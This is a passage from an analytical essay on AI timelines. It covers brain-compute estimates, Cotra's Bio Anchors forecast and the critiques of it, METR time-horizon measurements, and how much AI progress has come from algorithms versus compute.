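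He also had to guess how much people would pay for the hardware. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when real people were plentiful and cheap, and concluded that AI would have to wait for the price to fall. AI companies now spend far more than that on a single training run. In *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American, he later forecast that machines doing 10¹⁴ instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. His estimate of the computing power needed had risen only tenfold since 1988, which would account for a few years' delay at most. The rest of the delay must have come from a change in his view of how soon people would put the hardware to use.

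### Why estimates of the brain differ so much

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does.

The method Joe Carlsmith trusted most estimates the brain's computation from its parts. If the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on about one signal a second, and each signal takes about one FLOP to reproduce, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Allowing for other estimates of the FLOPs per signal, he found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

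Another method, which Moravec used, starts with a brain region whose job computers can already do and scales up the compute they need to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this method less weight, partly because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does and partly because the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain. Recent neural-network models of retinal neurons also point to higher figures than Moravec's. Carlsmith only briefly mentioned a method based on how much information moves around the brain.

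The remaining method uses physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most:

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second

If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs a second. Carlsmith thought the requirement was unlikely to exceed limits of this kind, although he didn't consider the argument conclusive.

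In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimate 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. They start from much the same synapse count but multiply it by 1,000, because researchers who trained an artificial network to predict the signals of one common type of brain cell needed about 1,000 artificial neurons. They then multiply by 100, because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second and they count each opportunity to fire as computation, whether or not the neuron fires. They compare counting only the signals to measuring a file's size by counting its 1s.

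Moravec disagrees with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mainly about what a program needs to copy. Moravec estimated the computation needed by the most efficient program that does the retina's job, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the computation needed to reproduce the cell's behaviour. These amounts can be very different. Predicting exactly how a tossed coin will tumble takes a lot of arithmetic, but a program that only needs heads or tails can pick a random bit. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that a synapse contains hundreds of proteins, which would be unnecessary if a single number could describe what it does. But some of those proteins must be there to build, fuel and repair the synapse, and a computer program doesn't need them.

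The physical limit casts doubt on the highest figure, 10²¹ FLOP/s. At that rate, the brain could erase only about seven bits per operation. Ordinary arithmetic circuits erase many more, so the brain would have to be almost perfectly efficient. Most of the 10²¹ operations are probably needed only to simulate cells on a computer, and a design that doesn't simulate cells could avoid them.

The range from 10¹³ to 10²¹ spans eight orders of magnitude. At the growth rates used earlier (2.5-fold a year for hardware and threefold for algorithms), combined progress would cover that range in about nine years. This is a large error for a forecast, but smaller than one might expect from a factor of a hundred million.

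The compute needed to run a brain also doesn't determine the compute needed to train an AGI, which depends on how efficiently the AGI learns and therefore on its design. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that an AGI could learn from about 30 years of experience, as a person does. Thirty years is roughly 10⁹ seconds, so at 10²¹ FLOP per second, training would take 10³⁰ FLOP. (Using a chip company's figures instead, they get nearly 10³⁵.) Cotra started with a brain estimate about five orders of magnitude lower but still got 10³⁰ FLOP or more for training a network, because she assumed that AI would need much more experience than a child.

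### How Cotra turned the brain into a date

In her 2020 Bio Anchors report, Cotra tried to include the compute needed for training. She forecast transformative AI, which she defined by its effect on the world. Astral Codex Ten explains the calculation in rounded numbers.

She assumed the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and allowed an AI system ten times as much, partly because a comparison of natural and human designs suggested that natural ones usually perform better. She also assumed a network uses about ten FLOP/s for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training. A network using that much computation would therefore have 10¹⁵ parameters, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Experiments on smaller networks suggested that training it would take at least 10³⁰ FLOP, and more if feedback on its performance came after a long delay.

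Nobody knew how long that wait would be, or whether a network was the right comparison, so she used six anchors and weighted each one.

| Anchor | What it counts | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network with feedback after hours | 10³³ | 30% |
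| Long horizon | The same network with feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has room to specify, and slow feedback | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% of the probability lies outside all six anchors. Each anchor is the centre of a wide spread, and Cotra's medians for the network anchors are somewhat higher than these rounded figures. The spreads combine into a probability distribution over the compute that transformative AI would need with 2020 methods.

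She then forecast how much compute the largest project could afford. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so 10³³ FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion, far more than the world's annual output. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of a country's GDP. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is then:

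chance by year t = probability that the requirement ≤ effective compute affordable in year t

This gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

To see which inputs matter, suppose an estimate uses three anchors for the compute AGI needs: 10³⁰ FLOP with 30% probability, 10³³ with 45% and 10³⁶ with 25%. The largest training run in 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, so the gaps are 7, 10 and 13 orders of magnitude. The substitution model's formula turns these gaps into dates.

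| Requirement | Weight | Year if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 30% | 2038 | 2033 | 2027 |
| 10³³ | 45% | 2045 | 2038 | 2030 |
| 10³⁶ | 25% | 2053 | 2043 | 2033 |

The median is the middle row, where the chance passes 50%. At 3.6-fold growth, the forecast is 30% by 2033, 75% by 2038 and 100% by 2043. Cotra's full version replaces these jumps with a smooth curve and slows growth as spending approaches its limit, which is partly why her median is later.

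Raising growth from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold brings the median forward by about eight years. The compute requirement would have to fall by between four and five orders of magnitude to have the same effect. A forecaster in 2020 could therefore have been badly wrong about the brain's compute and still made a better forecast than one who was wrong about growth.

### What critics said about the method

Holden Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy when it published the report, responded to Yudkowsky's comparison with the brain's 20 watts. He wrote that he would take a forecast based on power use seriously if power behaved as compute does. According to Astral Codex Ten, this meant AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power level, and begin to succeed at tasks like vision just as its power use approached the brain's. Compute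 roughly met these conditions in 2021. This is a good reason to prefer FLOP to watts, but it is better evidence for a loose connection between compute and ability than for any particular estimate of the compute AGI needs.

Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's treatment of algorithms against the past. Her rate implied that algorithms had improved about fiftyfold since 2006, so researchers with 2006 methods and fifty times the compute should have been able to match the AI of 2021. They couldn't have, because deep networks didn't yet work. The definition of effective compute depends on such comparisons. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures an efficiency gain by how much more compute the older method would need to reach the same level, and sometimes no amount would be enough.

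Mark Xu, commenting on the debate, suggested that each method improves with compute only over a certain range, and that new methods often help mainly by extending that range. On this view, effective compute can still measure progress over short periods. But if "2020 methods" stop improving before they reach AGI, there may be no amount of compute that would be enough to reach it with those methods.

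Another criticism was that Cotra's estimate was too close to the usual forecast. According to a joke known as Platt's law, people always predict AI about 30 years ahead, and Cotra's median was 32 years away. Matthew Barnett checked this against a collection of past forecasts and found a median of about 25 years after excluding predictions later than 2100. Cotra may have made small choices that kept her result near the usual answer, but the same method gives a very different date with different growth rates.

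### How the forecast fared

Alexander concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the forecast got growth rates wrong. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and on the price of compute. Their larger error was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the measured rate was about 200%, or threefold. They also left out the lengthening of training runs, which was a smaller error.

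Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a study of image-recognition networks, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years for transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers could tune their methods directly to an image benchmark but had no transformative AI to test them on, and that progress might require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

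Her adjustment explains only part of the error. Halving every 16 months is a 1.7-fold improvement a year, so even the study's unadjusted figure would have left her well short of threefold. Later research found that the measured pace can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains. The measured rate is still disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates of three- to fourfold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold a year for newer models matching earlier models' capabilities.

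On Alexander's figures, algorithms account for about three quarters of the total error, measured in orders of magnitude. The 2025 recalculation he draws on finds an error in training compute nearly as large as the one in algorithms. It compares the measurements with the interactive version of Davidson's model, in which effective compute grew only about 2.5-fold a year, against a measured rate of about 12-fold. Training compute had grown about fourfold a year, while the model had it growing less than twofold. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5-fold a year (1.32 for price, 1.41 for spending and 1.32 for algorithms), so neither forecaster expected the 3.6-fold rate to last.

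The corrected date of 2030 depends on a lower compute requirement as well as on the measured growth rates that Alexander credits for it. In the recalculation of Davidson's model, the new growth rates alone move full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from cutting the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000.

The lower requirement was based on AI capabilities rather than on the brain. It combined a judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research with Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. According to the recalculation, the true share might be as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%. So the forecast that matches current opinion contains a new estimate of the compute requirement, which the anchors were supposed to provide.

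A better treatment of uncertainty would have helped in 2020. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra used fixed values for price trends and algorithmic progress where she could have used distributions. In the three-anchor version, a forecaster who is certain of 3.6-fold growth sees no chance of AGI by 2030. If the forecaster instead considers the three growth rates in the table equally likely, the chance rises to 25% with the same anchors and weights.

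Tests at the time made the model look less sensitive to its assumptions than it was. A 2022 test on Astral Codex Ten changed the weights, assumed faster algorithmic progress and a slower fall in the price of compute, and cut the spending limit to a tenth. The median forecast moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But several of these changes move the forecast in opposite directions, so the test couldn't show how much the result depended on algorithms alone.

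### The objection about Moore's law

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that the whole report rests on one assumption, that Moore's law will continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, somebody will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution, and the elaborate anchors add little. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor strikes first, and that the report usefully calculated when there would be enough compute. He also thinks AGI is on course to arrive before Moore's law fails.

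The objection is much stronger for late dates than for early ones. In the three-anchor version, if the price of compute had stopped falling in 2020, growth would drop from 3.6-fold to about 2.7-fold a year and the median would move from 2038 to 2043. Most of the early growth comes from spending. Once spending reaches its limit, growth can come only from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. At Cotra's rates, the next three orders of magnitude would then take about 13 years, or about 26 if prices stopped falling. The half of her distribution beyond 2052 therefore depended heavily on Moore's law, unlike the possibility of AGI in the 2030s.

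Nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper and spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander concedes that algorithmic progress turned out to matter far more than Moore's law.

### One bad input, or the unknown one

On a favourable reading, the method worked except for its estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. Progress since 2020 has mostly been smooth and measurable. Alexander says that no change of the kind Yudkowsky expected has made effective compute useless as a measure, and he considers the shift to models that use more compute to think before they answer too small to count. In the three-anchor version, correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress moves the median from 2038 to 2031.

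Yudkowsky can answer that he had said nobody knew this number. Of his three factors, Cotra forecast the price of compute well and the effect of knowledge badly. Correcting the error also moved the date closer, as he had predicted. But he had expected a new paradigm to replace deep learning before 2050, and instead researchers improved deep learning faster than Cotra had assumed.

Cotra's critics were therefore right about where her method was weakest, though progress in algorithms could be measured, as she had argued. But nobody has built AGI, so nobody has checked whether 10³³ FLOP, or any of the other anchors, is close to the compute it needs. An estimate's agreement with today's forecasts is weak evidence for it, since today's forecasters may be wrong and cruder methods agree with them too. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg,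 later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, by asking when computers would match the brain's operations per second. They left out the compute needed for training, which by Cotra's reasoning made their dates too early, yet those dates are now closer to most forecasts than hers.

Later events can test the anchors. Training runs have passed 10²⁴ FLOP without producing AGI, which rules out the lifetime anchor for the methods used so far. Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has failed as well, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But Cotra's horizon is how long a system must wait for feedback while it learns, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. If systems that learned mostly from quick feedback can do hours of work, her short horizon looks more plausible than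 it did.

If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, it reaches 10³⁰ in 2027. If it reaches that level without producing AGI, a forecaster using the three-anchor version would drop the lowest requirement and divide its 30% between the other two, leaving 64% on 10³³ and 36% on 10³⁶. Her median would still be 2030. She can narrow the range this way only if AGI will descend from the methods developers are now scaling up. If it will come from a different method, these training runs provide very little evidence about how much compute it needs. She would then have only the brain to estimate from, which gives a range of eight orders of magnitude just for the compute needed to run AGI.

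## Whether a working design already exists

If the methods developers are now scaling up are enough to produce AGI, a working design already exists, and the question of how hardware affects timelines without one no longer applies. As of December 2026, the people who build and measure AI systems disagree about whether these methods are enough.

### How developers build AI systems now

Developers train a large neural network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Software can check the results of many of these tasks, such as writing programs and solving mathematics problems. The trained model runs as an agent. It chooses an action, such as running a program, reads the output, and chooses again until it finishes the job.

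This method has changed over time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared how well OpenAI's models predict text after the first stage of training, using the company's own record. He found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from the later stages. Anyone who said in 2023 that larger text predictors would be enough was therefore missing part of the design that developers use today. People who say that today's method is enough could be making the same mistake, although the part missing in 2023 took only a year or two to find.

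### The evidence that scale and refinement will be enough

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. It describes how hard the task is for people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

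METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, at about one hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also found that time horizons on METR's tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028, or in mid-2030 at the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025.

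Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AGI, and the horizons are imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current rate of growth, an error of that size would move a forecast by only about four months.

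*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers a wider range of work. It tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Developers achieved this without abandoning the basic method, so the method was probably not close to its limit in 2025. But a freelance project comes with a written brief and a defined product, and many jobs have neither.

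In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The group defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. AGI is broader than the first milestone but less demanding than the second.

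Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a speedup of about 1.7 times (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% under even the fastest of their models.

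The group then extended several trends, including how much AI speeds up researchers' work and what share of research tasks it automates. Most of these projections gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The methods are not fully independent, since several start from the same estimate or from Anthropic's own figures. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports the estimate. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, found the evidence of acceleration unsurprising but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

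### What the measurements leave out

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR's chart covers only software tasks. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, was responding to a horizon of about 16 hours for the model Claude Mythos Preview. At 80% success, the horizon for the same model was about four hours. A curve of the kind METR uses that passes through both points has a simple form:

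odds of success = 16 hours / length of task

For a four-hour task, the odds of success are 4 to 1, an 80% chance. If the curve holds at higher success rates, the model reaches 95% on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more short tasks. Marcus is right that the headline number makes the model look much more reliable than it is, but on this curve, doubling the 50% horizon doubles the others.

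A model with a 50% success rate may also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. In METR's tests on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learns which tasks a model can do will get better results than the average success rate implies.

The short forecasts are harder to reconcile with how agents perform inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculated from the companies' own data that agents reach 80% success on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates for OpenAI were 33 times longer. Part of this gap arises because METR timed people who were new to each project, and they could take up to ten times as long as an expert who knew it well.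 The remaining factor of about three is probably because real work is messier and harder to specify.

If both kinds of horizon were growing equally fast, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months. Naam thinks the delay is lengthening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. The company's figures look better at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the completion rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, although researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

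AI models' judgement has improved less clearly than their programming. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR nevertheless rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Epoch AI found a similar pattern. The three measures on which progress had sped up were mostly about programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

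### What might be missing

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI soon but still thinks the design is incomplete. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide) reports that he now expects it in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away. In an April 2026 interview he listed several unsolved problems. Models don't update their underlying knowledge from new experience, as people do, and they lose track of information over long tasks. They also make basic logical mistakes despite solving difficult mathematics problems, and they perform inconsistently.

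His list and his dates are consistent if ordinary research can solve these problems within two or three years. Developers already have partial substitutes, such as letting an agent write notes for itself and training a new model every few months. Someone who thinks these substitutes will keep improving can call the remaining work refinement, while someone who thinks learning on the job needs a different kind of training will say the design is missing, even if both expect AGI in 2029.

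Other researchers have put more weight on new methods. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He complained mainly that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and people to a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours and goes on to a better career. He expected it to take five to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as a person.

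Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, has argued for years that language models are a dead end for reaching human-level AI. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world, and that an agent needs to predict the consequences of its actions without putting everything into words. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change and use the predictions to plan.

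François Chollet, the creator of the ARC reasoning tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this standard, a high score after enormous amounts of practice is weak evidence of intelligence. He favours combining neural networks with a search for short programs that solve a problem from a few examples.

Sutskever's and Chollet's complaints are both about inefficient learning, which doesn't by itself prevent AGI. A system that needs 100 times as much practice as a person can still do a person's work if developers can supply the practice. Inefficiency then raises the compute requirement, as in the substitution model, and better hardware helps to meet it. But some work offers little to practise on, such as starting a new field of science or running an organisation through an unprecedented crisis. If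 much human intellectual work is like that, extra compute won't make up for the lack of a more efficient way to learn.

The results so far support the view that present methods will achieve a great deal. Language models can now do work that takes a skilled programmer a day, so anyone who thought they lacked something necessary for it was wrong. The results are much weaker evidence about judgement and learning on the job, because the tests mostly consist of separate tasks with clear goals.

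Forecasters outside the AI companies have given much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

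This milestone is stricter than AGI in one respect, because a single occupation where the best people stay ahead is enough to delay it. Respondents also had to assume that the milestone would be reached this century, so without that assumption their medians could only be the same or later. They answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic. But a few months of news and a stricter definition probably don't explain a 20-year gap. The panel and the AI Futures Project seem to disagree about how much professional work resembles tasks AI can already do.

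### What the answer means for hardware

If today's method is a working design, engineers can measure what a new machine would do for it. Training and running these networks consists mostly of multiplying large blocks of numbers and moving the results between chips. A new machine may speed up only part of this work, and the rest then limits the gain:

overall speedup = 1 / (share not sped up + share sped up / speedup of that share)

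Suppose a machine does some part of the work 100 times faster. With the growth rates used earlier, the substitution model gives these savings:

| Share of the work that runs 100 times faster | Overall speedup | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 2.3 years |
| 90% | 9.2 | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4 months |
| 10% | 1.1 | 19 days |

A forecaster can find the right row by testing the machine on an existing model.

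We can have a working design without knowing how much compute it needs, though. The AI Futures Project used to infer the compute requirement for fully automated programming from METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a serious weakness, because nobody knows which horizon would be long enough or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers and extend that trend. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. If that gain doubles every six months, AI will make them three times as fast after a year. This method still requires a guess about how large a speedup amounts to full automation.

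If something is missing, nobody can calculate in advance how hardware would affect that part. But the uncertainty is smaller than it was for McCarthy, because most of the current candidates are also neural networks. LeCun's world models and a language model that learned continually would both mostly do the same kind of arithmetic as today's systems, so a faster AI chip would probably help with either. Chollet's search for programs or Byrnes's brain-like design might use hardware quite differently.

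### Using current AI to find the missing part

Present methods might also fall short of AGI but still produce AI that helps researchers find what is missing. How soon they find a working design would then depend on how much useful research today's AI can do.

At OpenAI, people still supply most of the ideas. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that staff who worked on later training stages and on safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on the first training stage said they had developed solutions together with an AI agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought people were still better at judging which ideas were worth pursuing, but was not at all sure this would last. In Epoch AI's October 2026 test,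 two models also fell well short of a recent training method that people had developed and the models had not seen.

Agents are already valuable as assistants. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If that answer reflects the work they would lose without agents, six people with agents do as much work as ten without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In answer to a separate question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute.

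A general speedup in research would help people find a missing idea sooner, even if AI never thought of it. If finding the idea would take ten years at the old pace, a speedup of 1.7 would cut the wait to about six. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's estimate for Anthropic comes from scores on well-specified tests. The estimate measures how quickly a company is improving its present methods, and the search for a different method could be going no faster than before. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

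Extra hardware can bring the design date forward to the extent that AI can do the research. In the earlier example of a 20-year search for a design, a machine 100 times faster saved almost six years but left 14 years of human work. If agents could take over half of that work and do it 100 times faster, the saving would rise to nearly 13 years. To have this effect, the new machine would have to run today's AI models or the experiments they design.

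## How much progress has come from computing power and how much from ideas

If AI has improved mostly because computers became more powerful, a much better computer should bring AGI noticeably closer. Such a computer would matter less if most of the improvement came from better methods. Researchers have been measuring the two contributions since 2020. Early results seemed to separate them cleanly, but later experiments showed that some of the most useful methods help little without a large computer.

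### Measuring ideas in units of compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. If an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP of training to reach some score and a new one needs 10¹⁹, the new method is worth a tenfold increase in compute.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, trained later image-recognition networks and recorded how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years, the figure Cotra used in Bio Anchors. They estimated that better hardware cut the cost of a fixed amount of computation only 11-fold over the same period, so better methods did more than better chips to reduce the cost of reaching AlexNet's accuracy.

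Developers also moved on to models that took far more compute to train than AlexNet. OpenAI calculated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold since 2012, largely because developers used more chips for longer. On a log scale, that is more than three times as large as a 44-fold increase.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for programs that predict text. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation in which one part of a model's error shrinks with more parameters and another part shrinks with more training data. They counted better methods as extra parameters and extra data. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add. If each doubled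 every 16 months, for example, the compute needed for a given result would halve every eight months.

Their overall estimate of the halving time was also eight months, with a plausible range of about 5 to 14. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain a year. Even so, they found that growth in compute contributed more to the improvement than better methods did. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and at those two rates, compute accounts for 57% of the progress on a log scale and methods for 43%.

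The "algorithmic" part of progress includes much that isn't an algorithm, such as better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Better data comes partly from ideas about how to filter text and partly from collecting more of it, which takes machines and labour.

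Their largest training runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Tests this small fairly measure newer training methods only if a method helps about as much at every scale.

### Methods whose value grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tested that assumption and found that it fails for some of the most important methods. They started from an estimate, based on Ho and colleagues' work, that algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed improvements from a modern language model to see how much worse it became. At small scale, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding others from published research brought the total to less than a hundredfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

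Gundlach and colleagues found much of the rest by training models at a range of sizes. Before 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The Transformer, which replaced it, processes each word by drawing directly on the earlier words in the passage. As compute grew, the Transformer's error fell faster than the LSTM's, so its advantage kept widening. A modern Transformer and a "retro" one without the improvements made after 2017 differed much less in how they scaled. Extrapolating to the largest models, the researchers could account for a gain of almost 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to the Transformer.

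Another such change corrected a rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. A 2020 rule implied that if compute grew a thousandfold, the network should have about 155 times as many parameters. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study put the figure at about 32 and recommended more data instead. The old rule wastes little compute near the scale where researchers derived it, but it wastes more as models grow.

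Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers for a method called mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network for each piece of text. In his example, it is worth 1.1 times the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times at 10²⁵. If the advantage grows at a steady rate between those points and beyond them, it looks like this:

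| Training compute (FLOP) | How much more compute the old method would need |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.85 times (the new method is worse) |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 times |
| 10²¹ | 1.4 times |
| 10²³ | 2.4 times |
| 10²⁵ | 4 times |

How much credit an idea gets depends on whether it is counted before or after the growth in compute. Suppose a laboratory used an old method at 10²⁰ FLOP and now uses a new one at 10²⁵. The new method counts as a 10% gain if the laboratory adopted it before buying the larger computers, and as a fourfold gain if it adopted it afterwards, with compute credited for the rest. Since the overall change is the same either way, there is no single correct split between hardware and ideas. In Gundlach and colleagues' results, the gain from ideas is less than a hundredfold at small scale and thousands of times at large scale, and the difference could be credited to either ideas or hardware.

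Hardware gains therefore shorten timelines more than the substitution model implied. In that model, hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so a one-time hundredfold gain in hardware saves 2.3 years. If half of the measured algorithmic progress happened only because compute was growing, the same gain would also make existing methods more effective, and would save about 3.7 years. If all the measured progress depended on scale, it would save five years, the upper limit in the bottleneck model.

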